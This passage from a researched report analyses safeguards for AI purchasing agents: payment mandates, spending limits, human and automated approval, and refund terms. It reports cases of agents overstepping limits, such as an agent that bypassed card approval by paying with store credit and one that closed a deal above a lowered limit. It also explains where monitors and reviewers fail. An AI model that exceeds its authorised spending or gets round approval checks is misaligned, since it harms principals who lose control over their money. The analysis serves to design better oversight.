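A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers the purchase of one pair of women's size 9 limited-edition gold trainers from a single named shop. Suppose the user also limits the payment to $200.

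1. The agent drafts the open mandates and repeats back to the user what it is going to buy. The trusted surface displays the mandates, and the user confirms his identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs. The mandates contain the agent's own cryptographic key, so no other program can use them. In the sample, the checkout mandate expires after one hour.
2. The user leaves. The agent finds the trainers at $199 and goes to the checkout, where the merchant issues a signed description of the basket.
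3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. Both include a *hash* of the merchant's description, a short code computed from its text, so neither mandate works for a different basket.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. Its code verifies the signatures, tests $199 against the $200 limit and issues a token for the payment.
5. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandates. Its code confirms that this is the basket it signed and that the shop, the item and the quantity are ones the user allowed. Only then does it start the payment.
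6. The payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this basket, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

The agent's signature protects the user very little, because an agent that chooses the wrong purchase will also sign it. The protection comes from the constraints the user signed and from other companies' code, which checks the basket against those constraints. The merchant would have rejected a basket with two pairs, and the credential provider would not have issued a token at a price of $229.

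The division of work also keeps the budget from the seller. The payment mandate contains the limit and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The seller sees only the checkout mandate, though an agent can still reveal its budget while haggling.

### What the constraints can and cannot test

A checkout mandate can catch wrong purchases that a spending cap would let through, if the user can name the acceptable goods beforehand. In another of AP2's examples, the user will take either red or blue shoes, plus one pair of socks. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails the test, and so does one with shoes and no socks.

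Many requests are vaguer than that. In one example from the documentation, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can check the number of tickets and the price. It can check "close to the main stage" only if somebody lists every acceptable seat or defines a new type of constraint, which the protocol permits. Otherwise the agent has to judge whether a seat is close enough. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can refuse to proceed until the user returns to confirm.

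The tests also can't detect a mandate that misstates what the user wanted, because they compare the basket only with the mandate. If he wanted size 8 and the agent wrote size 9 in the mandate, every later check will pass, and he can catch the mistake only on the trusted surface before he signs.

The specification recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. An hour is plenty for trainers that are on sale now, but the documentation also gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take months. A mandate that lasts that long may still be valid after the user has bought shoes elsewhere.

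After presenting an open mandate, an agent must wait for a rejection before presenting another, so that it does not buy twice. This rule depends on the agent alone, because a shop cannot see what the agent has shown to other shops. A credential provider could enforce the rule by recording the mandates it has already honoured.

### When the user approves the final basket

AP2 calls the purchase above *human not present*. In its other mode, *human present*, the agent shops but stops at checkout. The trusted surface shows the final basket, and the user signs the closed mandates himself. There are no constraints to test, because his signature covers this basket at this price. The merchant and the credential provider only verify that the signature is genuine and the basket unchanged.

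This mode can catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a constraint against, such as booking a hotel beside a motorway. But the user has to be available, so an agent working overnight cannot buy tickets the moment they go on sale. The specification notes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this mode, since the user is at the screen anyway.

### The protocol's current status

AP2 is not yet an industry standard. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), Google's donation of the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys over passwords, became public on April 28, 2026. Mastercard contributed its Verifiable Intent framework at the same time. The Alliance describes both as an initial foundation for specifications that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa,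 is developing. Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent serves as evidence, which matters if a purchase is disputed.

The published version of AP2 was still 0.2 in August 2026, and the eventual standard may differ. For now, a mandate protects the user only at shops and payment companies that check it.

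### Card and wallet controls

A principal who cannot wait for a standard can give the agent a restricted card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that a firm can issue to each of its agents, with limits per purchase and per period, such as $100 a purchase and $1,000 a month. A card can also be limited to certain merchants, such as airlines and hotels for an AI travel agent, or to a single use.

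The firm can also connect its own software to the card. Stripe then sends that software a request each time the agent tries to pay, and the software can compare the charge with the order the agent was supposed to place. It has two seconds by default to answer, after which the card's standing rules apply. Two seconds is too short for a person to review the charge, so any human approval has to come before the agent tries to pay.

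Even a card limit can be slightly exceeded, because a merchant first reserves an amount and may collect more when it takes the money a day or two later. In one of Stripe's examples, the firm authorises $75 and the merchant collects $92. An $80 limit per purchase would have allowed the $75 authorisation without preventing the $92 charge. The firm can dispute the extra $17, but it must do so within 110 days.

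Fireblocks, which provides wallets for digital currency, offers similar controls for agents that pay for online services automatically. The agent never holds the wallet's cryptographic keys and must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. Fireblocks warns in its documentation that the agent "enforces no spending limit of its own". The agent can check that the wallet contains enough money, but it will pay whatever the merchant quotes from a funded wallet unless a rule set at Fireblocks forbids it. A firm can cap spending per payment and per hour or day, list the permitted recipients, and require a person's approval above a threshold. Fireblocks also advises keeping the balance small, because these payments are irreversible and the balance limits the loss even if the other rules are wrong.

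Both companies are describing their own products, and independent tests might find gaps. A spending limit is also weaker if the agent can control its settings. Stripe lets firms connect agents that can create new cards, and an agent with that permission could issue itself another card with a new limit. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve every change to the rules. Human approval also offers no protection if the agent can access the confirmation channel.

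### A limit that changed after the agent checked it

Reid and colleagues illustrate another failure with a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which a manager realises that he meant $10,000. He lowers the limit in the company's access-management system, which records what each agent may do. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

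The company had put the limit in software and corrected it in time, but the agent never looked it up again. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal, and that the marketplace could provide a cooling-off period. Rereading the limit immediately before the commitment would also have worked in this case, without taking anyone's time.

Moving the limit to the payment system could have blocked the payment but not the agent's promise. If the agreed price was $15,000 and the manager had lowered the limit on the agent's card, the charge would have failed, but the agent would already have made the promise, leaving the company in much the same position as Heyneman with his sponsorship. An AP2 mandate can also go out of date. If the manager had signed one for $20,000 that was valid for a week, the credential provider's code would have approved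 $15,000 unless it had received the change. With a one-day mandate, the agent would have needed a new signature, and the manager could have entered the right figure.

### An approval tied to one way of paying

Benning's agent bought a swimsuit with store credit, bypassing an approval step that she says covers only credit cards. She told Mint that she had returned one swimsuit and asked the agent to suggest alternatives from the same site, and that she could not cancel the order it placed. Mint does not report the developer's account.

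If she is right, the developer had attached the approval to the means of payment instead of the purchase. A spending limit on a card has the same gap, because the agent can still spend the principal's money through gift cards, loyalty points, monthly invoices or a different card on file with the shop.

One remedy is to check each order when the agent places it, however it is paid for. AP2 does this by requiring the merchant to receive a suitable checkout mandate before completing any checkout. A shop following the protocol would have refused the swimsuit order for lack of a mandate, even though it could be paid for with store credit. A simpler precaution is to keep the agent out of shop accounts that hold credit or stored cards, although Benning would then have had to place the exchange order herself.

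### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

The costliest example, which involves no language model, is the failure of Knight Capital's automatic order router on August 1, 2012. Knight was a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares that year. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the router failed.

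Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on that function. That function had no working counter to stop it once an order was filled, because Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When trading opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight was left with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning) in others, and lost more than $460 million.

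Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but it had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so the router kept sending orders. If the positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. Knight also had no firm-wide threshold that would have stopped the orders.

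Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen that staff had to watch. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. When the market opened, senior staff saw the position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from. Ninety-seven automated emails had mentioned an error before trading began, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there as well.

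The SEC (2013) said that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have controls against such orders. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router was ordinary code, so replacing a language model with conventional software does not by itself make a limit safe. Knight had controls against erroneous orders in several systems, but those systems handled orders before they reached the router. A buying agent can have the same flaw. If the software around the agent approves a $300 order and a faulty browser tool then submits it forty times, the approval came too early to stop the duplicates.

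A hard stop that shut off the router whenever the $2 million account passed its limit might have interrupted legitimate customers' trades, because the account held positions from several sources. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, a control the SEC order also names, should rarely have interfered with normal business. A firm can do the same for a purchasing agent by checking the number of orders against the number of requests, so that one request for a printer cannot lead to forty orders.

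## Human approval above a value threshold

The calculations for spending caps assumed that an employee makes every purchase above the cap himself, taking six minutes for each. Under an approval threshold, the agent still finds the goods and fills in the forms, and the employee only checks the result, which should take less time. Whether the firm gains depends mostly on how often he notices a mistake.

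### Deriving the threshold

A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. The loss it prevents is the price, times the chance that the purchase is bad, times the share of the price that a bad purchase loses, times the *catch rate*, which is the share of bad purchases that the reviewer stops. The principal should therefore review a purchase when

**catch rate × error rate × share lost × price > cost of a review**

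and the price at which the two sides are equal is the threshold:

**threshold = cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × error rate × share lost)**

Suppose a review takes an employee of the invented firm two minutes, which costs $2. With the firm's 2% error rate and half the price lost on each error, the threshold is $200 if the reviewer catches every error. Reviewing the 90 purchases at $300 and the ten at $5,000 costs $200 a month and avoids $770 of expected loss, a net gain of $570. Redoing the two or so rejected purchases by hand would reduce that gain by about $12. If the agent erred 10% of the time, the threshold would fall to $40.

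The rule is an old one in decision theory. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) it appears in its simplest form, for a perfect reviewer: review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads figures off financial documents, adds a reviewer who misses things. If *q* is the chance that an item is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that the item is still wrong afterwards, then review pays only when

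*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

The rule above can also be solved for the agent's reliability instead of the price. On a $20 purchase the firm can lose $10, and a review costs $2, a fifth of that, so even a perfect reviewer is worth using only if the agent is less than 80% likely to be right. On a $5,000 purchase the threshold is 99.92%. A firm could also use the agent's confidence to choose which purchases to review, but it would need a different cut-off at every price.

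Human review can cost far more than a very small payment is worth. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, studied agents that pay automatically for online services, where the median payment was $0.007. At an assumed $1 per review, checking one such payment costs 143 times its value. In their test, the fraud checks cost $138 to protect $18 of payments, and human review accounted for $123 of that cost. The checks broke even at a median payment of about five cents. Both researchers work for Gordon AI, which builds such checks, so they had little reason to make them look uneconomic. They suggest that a person review the agent once enough suspicious payments have accumulated, instead of reviewing single payments.

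### A test with 1,053 reviewers

The catch rate is the least certain number in the formula. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the largest study of it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally asks its user to approve commands before it runs them. In *auto mode*, a second model reviews the commands instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

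The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Those six were about one in twenty of the 116 commands the automated reviewer missed. Using both reviewers in sequence would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

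At a catch rate of 13.6%, the hypothetical firm's threshold would rise from $200 to about $1,470. It would review only the ten large purchases, spending $20 a month to avoid $68 of expected loss, so its monthly gain would fall from $570 to $48. If it kept the $200 threshold, it would spend $200 a month to avoid about $105 of expected loss, a net loss of about $95.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to purchases. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were reading shell commands, lines of code whose effects can be hard to see, whereas most people can understand "lounge pass, $25". They were not working on their own systems, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, while an employee who approves a useless $5,000 order may have to explain it. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused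 harmless commands. It also does not say how it chose the moment of the swap, so testers who met the dangerous command late may have differed in other ways from those who met it early.

The test was also easier than approving purchases because the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a trip booked for the wrong week looks just like one booked for the right week.

### Approval fatigue

Engineers call the decline in attention *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because most prompts concern routine commands that should be approved. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the invented firm's purchases. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, and this contrast is better evidence that they pay less attention to permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they dislike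 it, not because they think it dangerous, but they must at least have read it.

Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, users had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for users to judge the action. For instance, a prompt to run a script named setup.py doesn't show what the script does.

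The formula assumes a fixed catch rate, but if the reviewer tires, each extra review lowers the value of the others. Suppose the firm's employee handles a month's approvals in one sitting and tires as Anthropic's testers did. With a $1,000 threshold, he reviews ten purchases and catches 17% of the bad ones, and the firm gains $65. With a $200 threshold, he reviews 100 purchases. The firm would lose $69 even if he still caught 17% of the bad ones, and $162 if he caught only 5%.

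People may also review expensive purchases more carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 70.1% of survey respondents said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. If the same is true of purchases, the catch rate is higher at $5,000 than at $300, which is another reason to keep the threshold high. But these are self-reports, and one practitioner interviewed described his own approach as hoping for the best.

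### Independent studies of people checking agents

Two studies by researchers without a product to sell found higher catch rates, in easier conditions. Another examined how people overlook an agent's mistakes.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Two of the unauthorised actions were purchases. Twelve of the 34 approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and eleven approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have wanted the insurance, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.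 All 18 decisions took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds each.

A second group of 35 first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked them, 19 of the 31 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass, nearly twice the rate in the group that had written no rules. It is unclear why people who had chosen to be asked approved more often.

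In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions on requests from an agent that handled email, documents and procurement. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. People who saw an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of those requests.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or misread evidence of it. A booking for the wrong week is similar to these hidden defects, while a declined card is a visible failure.

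The table applies the measured catch rates to the invented firm, at $2 a review.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Review above | Monthly gain | Gain if the threshold stays at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $200 | $570 | $570 |
| People supervising an everyday assistant | 59.6% | $336 | $278 | $259 |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 45% | $444 | $205 | $147 |
| Paid coding testers | 13.6% | $1,470 | $48 | −$95 |
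| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $4,000 | $5 | −$162 |

The studies probably differ most in how common the bad requests were. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. People who have just refused two requests look harder at the next one, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. At the invented firm 2% of purchases are bad, which is much closer to Anthropic's conditions, so the firm's catch rate is likely to fall well below 45% unless purchases are much easier to judge than commands.

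However, nobody in the two studies that report times spent as long as two minutes on a typical decision. An employee who takes that long and can see the original request might do better than any group in the table.

### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues also tested four versions of the display, with 20 people using each. The *ordinary prompt* briefly described the action. The second version added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's actions so far. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but summarized them in one sentence about what the action would do, linked to the steps that supported it. In their example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built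 it from the raw invoices.

The last column below estimates how much the firm would gain each month by reviewing its 100 larger purchases with each display. The estimate uses the study's median decision times instead of two minutes, and adds a $6 cost for redoing each rejected purchase by hand, whether or not the rejection was correct.

| Display | Bad requests stopped | Good requests approved | Median time | Gain for the firm |
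|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | $265 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 s | $332 |
| With restriction and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | $374 |
| With one-sentence consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s | $436 |

The estimated gains are optimistic, for the reason already given, but the ranking is informative. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the fuller displays cost the firm 12 to 37 cents more in reading time per purchase and avoided roughly 90 cents to $2.40 more in losses. With every display, unnecessary rejections cost more than reading time. The advantage of the one-sentence version over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, its rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

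For a purchase, the equivalent of the fourth display would show the user's request next to the basket and state the difference, such as "you asked for 12–19 May; this fare is for 19–26 May and the airline will not refund it". If the prompt gives only the seller and the amount, the reviewer has to remember the other details.

When an agent asks for approval also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause during a long task. Each pause takes a moment of the user's time, but if an error is found late, the user must search every step since the last check and the agent must redo the work. In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, pauses placed by the model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The model assumes that users recognise an error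 when they see it. In a preliminary study they sometimes did not, as with a hotel that cost slightly more than it should have but was better located for transport.

The couple who want a week in Lisbon could apply this by approving the dates, the district and the type of fare before the agent books anything. People do seem to read plans like this, and without that approval an error in the dates would spread from the flight to the hotel and the transfer.

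### Checking a purchase or making it

An employee who doubts he can spot a bad purchase can instead take the purchase back from the agent and make it himself. For the invented firm, this costs $6 instead of $2, but it avoids the agent's errors entirely if the employee makes none of his own.

If human approval catches less than a third of the agent's errors, it is never the best choice, whatever the purchase price. The firm should let the agent make purchases under $600 and make the rest itself, because a $2 check that catches one error in three is no better value than spending $6 to make the purchase itself and avoid every error. Anthropic's testers caught far less than a third. At their catch rate, having a human approve the ten large purchases gains the firm $48, while making those purchases itself gains $440.

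At a high enough price, a faultless human buyer is a better choice than an agent with even a good reviewer. On a $5,000 purchase, approval is better only if the reviewer catches more than 92% of errors. If the employee also gets 1% of his own purchases wrong, that threshold falls to 42%. The minimum catch rate for approval to be the best choice at some price then falls from a third to a sixth, which is still above 13.6%.

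Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) said they would divide the work in much the same way. They were happy to delegate searching and form-filling but wanted to make important decisions themselves, typically financial ones that are hard to reverse. The study also contains the best evidence in favour of supervision. On websites designed to manipulate visitors, people were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks when they were supervising an agent. Supervising took attention, since they had to follow the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions at the same time, and 13 participants said they had to guess at its reasons.

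### Automated reviewers

A reviewer made of software doesn't tire, and each check costs so little that the threshold formula would send it nearly every purchase. What limits it is its error rates. In March 2026 Anthropic published figures for the reviewer in auto mode:

- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, which is its rate of false alarms.
- It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.
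- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The reviewer works in two passes. A quick filter, told to err on the side of blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower pass then reconsiders the blocked actions, which removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission for a command that overwrites the project's history. A purchasing reviewer could make the same error if a user who once approved a business-class fare asks for "the usual flight".

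When the reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the human. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system built by the makers of the code editor Cursor. That system blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many bad actions it misses.

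Suppose an automated check cost the invented firm two cents per purchase, missed 17% of bad purchases and wrongly rejected 0.4% of good ones. Checking all 1,000 purchases would avoid $789 of expected loss. After paying $20 for the checks and about $123 to make the rejected purchases by hand, the firm would gain about $645 a month, more than it could gain from a perfect human reviewer.

There is little evidence that error rates for shell commands also apply to purchases. Srivastava and Paul tested conventional fraud checks on simulated payments, with thresholds set to flag about 10% of honest traffic. The checks caught almost all duplicate payments, but only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller charged 15–70% more than the quoted price, because honest prices varied by similar amounts. They did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. Allowing the checks to flag 20% of honest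 traffic raised the share of all attacks caught from 44% to 69%.

Anthropic's design would also need changes. Its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can persuade it to approve an action. The reviewer therefore cannot tell that the hotel is an hour from the centre, but if it were shown the hotel's page, it might be misled by the same planted text as the agent was.

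Combining automated and human review gave discouraging results in Yan's third group. An automated reviewer screened the 18 actions and passed ten on to people, including all seven that went too far. The 44 people in the group still approved those seven 46% of the time. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, and in March it said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review. That advice is sensible if the reviewer is careful, but Anthropic's own testers mostly were not.

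### Delay and lost deals

Someone at a keyboard can answer Anthropic's prompts within a few seconds, but a purchase request may have to wait until morning. If Heyneman's agent had needed approval for commitments above, say, $500, it could have negotiated all night and left him a request to approve instead of a bill. That would have taken him less effort than checking every email, but the organisers might have given the speaking slot to someone else by the time he woke.

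Requests also wait longer as the reviewer gets busier. In a simple queue where requests arrive at random and reviews average two minutes, the average wait is two minutes if reviews fill half the reviewer's day, 18 minutes if they fill 90% and 38 minutes if they fill 95%. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this in the review rule by counting the delay that each minute of review causes to everything behind it, so the busier the reviewer, the more likely an error must be to justify a check.

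Lost deals change the formula more than waiting time does, because their cost rises with the price. Suppose that 5% of the purchases held for review fall through, and that each would have been 10% cheaper than the next best offer. Delay then costs 0.5% of the price on average, which is half of the 1% loss that a perfect reviewer prevents. The invented firm's threshold doubles to $400, and its gain falls from $570 to $230. If delay cost 1% of the price or more, no purchase would be worth reviewing.

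### Approval and prices in Punjab

An experiment in Pakistan suggests how large that percentage can be when humans do the buying. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab and about 600 of its procurement officers, who buy ordinary goods such as pens, paper and cleaning products for public offices. An officer chooses the supplier and takes delivery, but a separate agency, the Accountant General's office, must approve the paperwork before the supplier gets paid. The office can keep asking for more documents.

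The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group received $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval, and for its other purchases the approvers could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn bonuses for value for money, a third had both changes and a fourth had neither. The researchers then compared what the groups paid for the same goods in about 21,000 purchases.

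Officers with more freedom paid 8–9% less for the same goods in the same quantities, so the saving did not come from buying inferior goods. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The saving depended on how slow the approvers were. Bandiera and colleagues measured slowness by the share of purchases that each district's approvers left until the last month of the financial year. Where that share was below 22%, extra freedom made no difference to prices. Under the slowest approvers, it lowered prices by up to 20%. VoxDev's research summary *Autonomy* (2020) puts the average saving under slow approvers at about 15%. Slow approval can raise prices because suppliers who expect to be paid late charge more. Some approvers may also have wanted bribes, and the researchers could not separate the two causes with their data. They did not plan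 this comparison before the experiment began, so it deserves less weight than the average effect.

If approval raised the invented firm's prices by 9%, reviewing its 100 larger purchases would cost about $6,900 a month to avoid at most $770 of errors. A price increase of 0.75% would cancel the $570 gain. But a colleague who answers within the hour is more like Punjab's prompt approvers, whose approval did not measurably raise prices. The experiment therefore measured the cost of slow approval, among officers who may have had interests of their own, and the approvers may well have kept some of them honest. Officers with cash to spend still faced an audit after the end of the year.

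When interviewers asked what would harm their careers, far more of the officers named incomplete documents than overpaying as a severe problem, although the government's stated aim was value for money. This finding applies to any approval system, because an approver can easily see that a form is missing but has to look up the price of pens to see that an officer paid too much for them.

### Needing approval as a bargaining position

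Requiring approval may also benefit the principal in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom to concede, for instance because he acts for someone whose instructions he cannot change. The political scientist Robert Putnam applied the idea to diplomacy in 1988. A government whose treaties need ratification at home can tell the other side that its parliament would reject further concessions, and the fewer agreements the parliament would accept, the better the terms the government can obtain. The risk is that no agreement will satisfy both sides.

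The Lisbon tour operator advertises the week at $2,600 and would still profit at $2,000. The couple's agent offers $2,300 and says that it must ask them about anything higher. If the operator accepts, he makes $300 more than his minimum. If he holds out for the full price, he makes $600 more, but only if the couple say yes. He does better to accept if he puts the chance of a yes below one half, and the approval requirement then saves the couple $300 off the advertised price.

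The approval requirement gives the couple a bargaining advantage only because they might refuse. If the operator knows that they approve 97% of what their agent brings them, he can expect $582 on average from holding out, so he has no reason to accept $300. A principal who approves requests without thinking loses both this advantage and the protection against the agent's errors.

If the agent reveals that it can spend $2,300 without asking, an operator who would have settled for $2,100 will ask for $2,300, much as sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment raised their offers to the buyer's stated budget. It is safer for the agent to say that the couple must approve the deal, without giving the figure. Even then, the operator may sell to another customer who can pay at once.

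Schelling and Putnam wrote about people, and the negotiation experiments described earlier had no approval step, so it is unclear how a language model on the selling side would respond to "I have to ask." A seller's agent might hold back its best price until the buyer's principal has objected once. An approval threshold would then add a round of haggling without lowering the final price.

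## Reversible commitments and cooling-off periods

A reviewer has to spot a mistake before the agent pays, but many mistakes become obvious only later, such as when the dates clash with the calendar or the parcel contains the wrong size. A reversible commitment lets the principal undo the purchase at that point. The agent still makes as many errors, and the principal recovers the money only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

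### Holds, staged payments and escrow

The earliest form of reversibility is a *hold*. The seller sets the goods aside for a fixed time, and the buyer owes nothing unless he confirms. If Heyneman's agent had asked the Davos organisers to hold the sponsorship until noon, he would have woken to a reservation he could ignore. The seller can't offer the goods to anyone else during the hold, so he will want to keep it short or charge for it. When a hold lapses, the reservation ends, but this does not bring back offers the buyer turned down while relying on it.

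Holds work well with human approval. If sellers hold goods overnight at no charge, deals don't fall through while awaiting review, so the hypothetical firm keeps its approval threshold at $200 instead of raising it to $400. If nobody reads the request, the hold expires and the firm misses a purchase instead of making a bad one.

In a *staged payment*, the buyer pays in instalments as the seller delivers. Suppose the firm's agent orders $5,000 of shelving in four instalments of $1,250, and an employee sees from the first delivery that the shelves are too deep. If the contract lets the firm stop after any stage, it loses at most the $1,250 it has paid. Otherwise, it still owes the other $3,750. The seller will charge for waiting longer for his money and for the risk of being left with half-finished custom work.

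With *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered what the contract describes. This protects the buyer well against a seller who sends nothing or the wrong thing, but poorly against errors by the buyer's own agent. If the agent orders size 9 instead of size 8 and the seller sends size 9, the seller is entitled to the money. Escrow covers an agent's errors only if the buyer may reject the goods for any reason, in which case it works like a refundable sale with a third party holding the money.

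### Refundable terms and withdrawal rights

After the purchase, the principal depends on a refund. The seller may offer one in the contract, or the law may give the buyer a *withdrawal right*, which lets him cancel within a set period without giving a reason. The next section covers which buyers have such rights and when a card company must step in. The seller gets back goods that may have lost value, and the buyer may have to pay for postage or a restocking fee. Neither gets back the time spent on the transaction. A couple who cancel a wrongly booked hotel two days before they travel get their money back but still need to find somewhere to stay.

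How much a refund helps depends on when buyers can judge what they bought. *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (Eidenmüller, 2011) uses the standard economic distinction between search, experience and credence goods. Buyers can judge search goods, such as loose fruit in a shop, by looking at them before paying. They can judge experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, only by using them, and cannot judge credence goods, such as a lawyer's advice, even afterwards. A withdrawal right is unnecessary for search goods and nearly useless for credence goods, whose buyers still don't know whether to withdraw when the period ends.

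Eidenmüller points out that distance selling turns search goods into experience goods, because buyers no longer see them before buying. Delegating to an agent has the same effect, since the principal may see neither the goods nor the web page. Credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, remain a problem for cooling-off periods. Reid and colleagues observe that errors in software surface quickly because a program can test the result, but that legal work needs a qualified person to check it. If an agent hires the wrong consultant, the principal may not find out within a month, let alone three days.

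### What reversibility is worth

Refundable terms usually cost more. They are worth buying when the extra cost, the *premium*, is less than the loss they avoid on average. As a share of the price, that means

**premium < error rate × share lost × chance the error is noticed in time**

If the hypothetical firm notices 80% of its agent's errors in time, the limit is 2% × 50% × 80% = 0.8% of the price. That is 16 cents on a $20 purchase, $2.40 on a $300 purchase and $40 on a $5,000 purchase. The same percentage applies to purchases of every size because the price appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

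Human approval, by contrast, costs about $2 per review regardless of the purchase price. The table compares the firm's average gain per purchase from refundable terms, at a 0.5% premium, with its gain from a review.

| Price | Refundable terms at 0.5% extra | Review that catches every error | Review that catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.06 | −$1.80 | −$1.97 |
| $300 | $0.90 | $1.00 | −$1.59 |
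| $5,000 | $15.00 | $48.00 | $4.80 |

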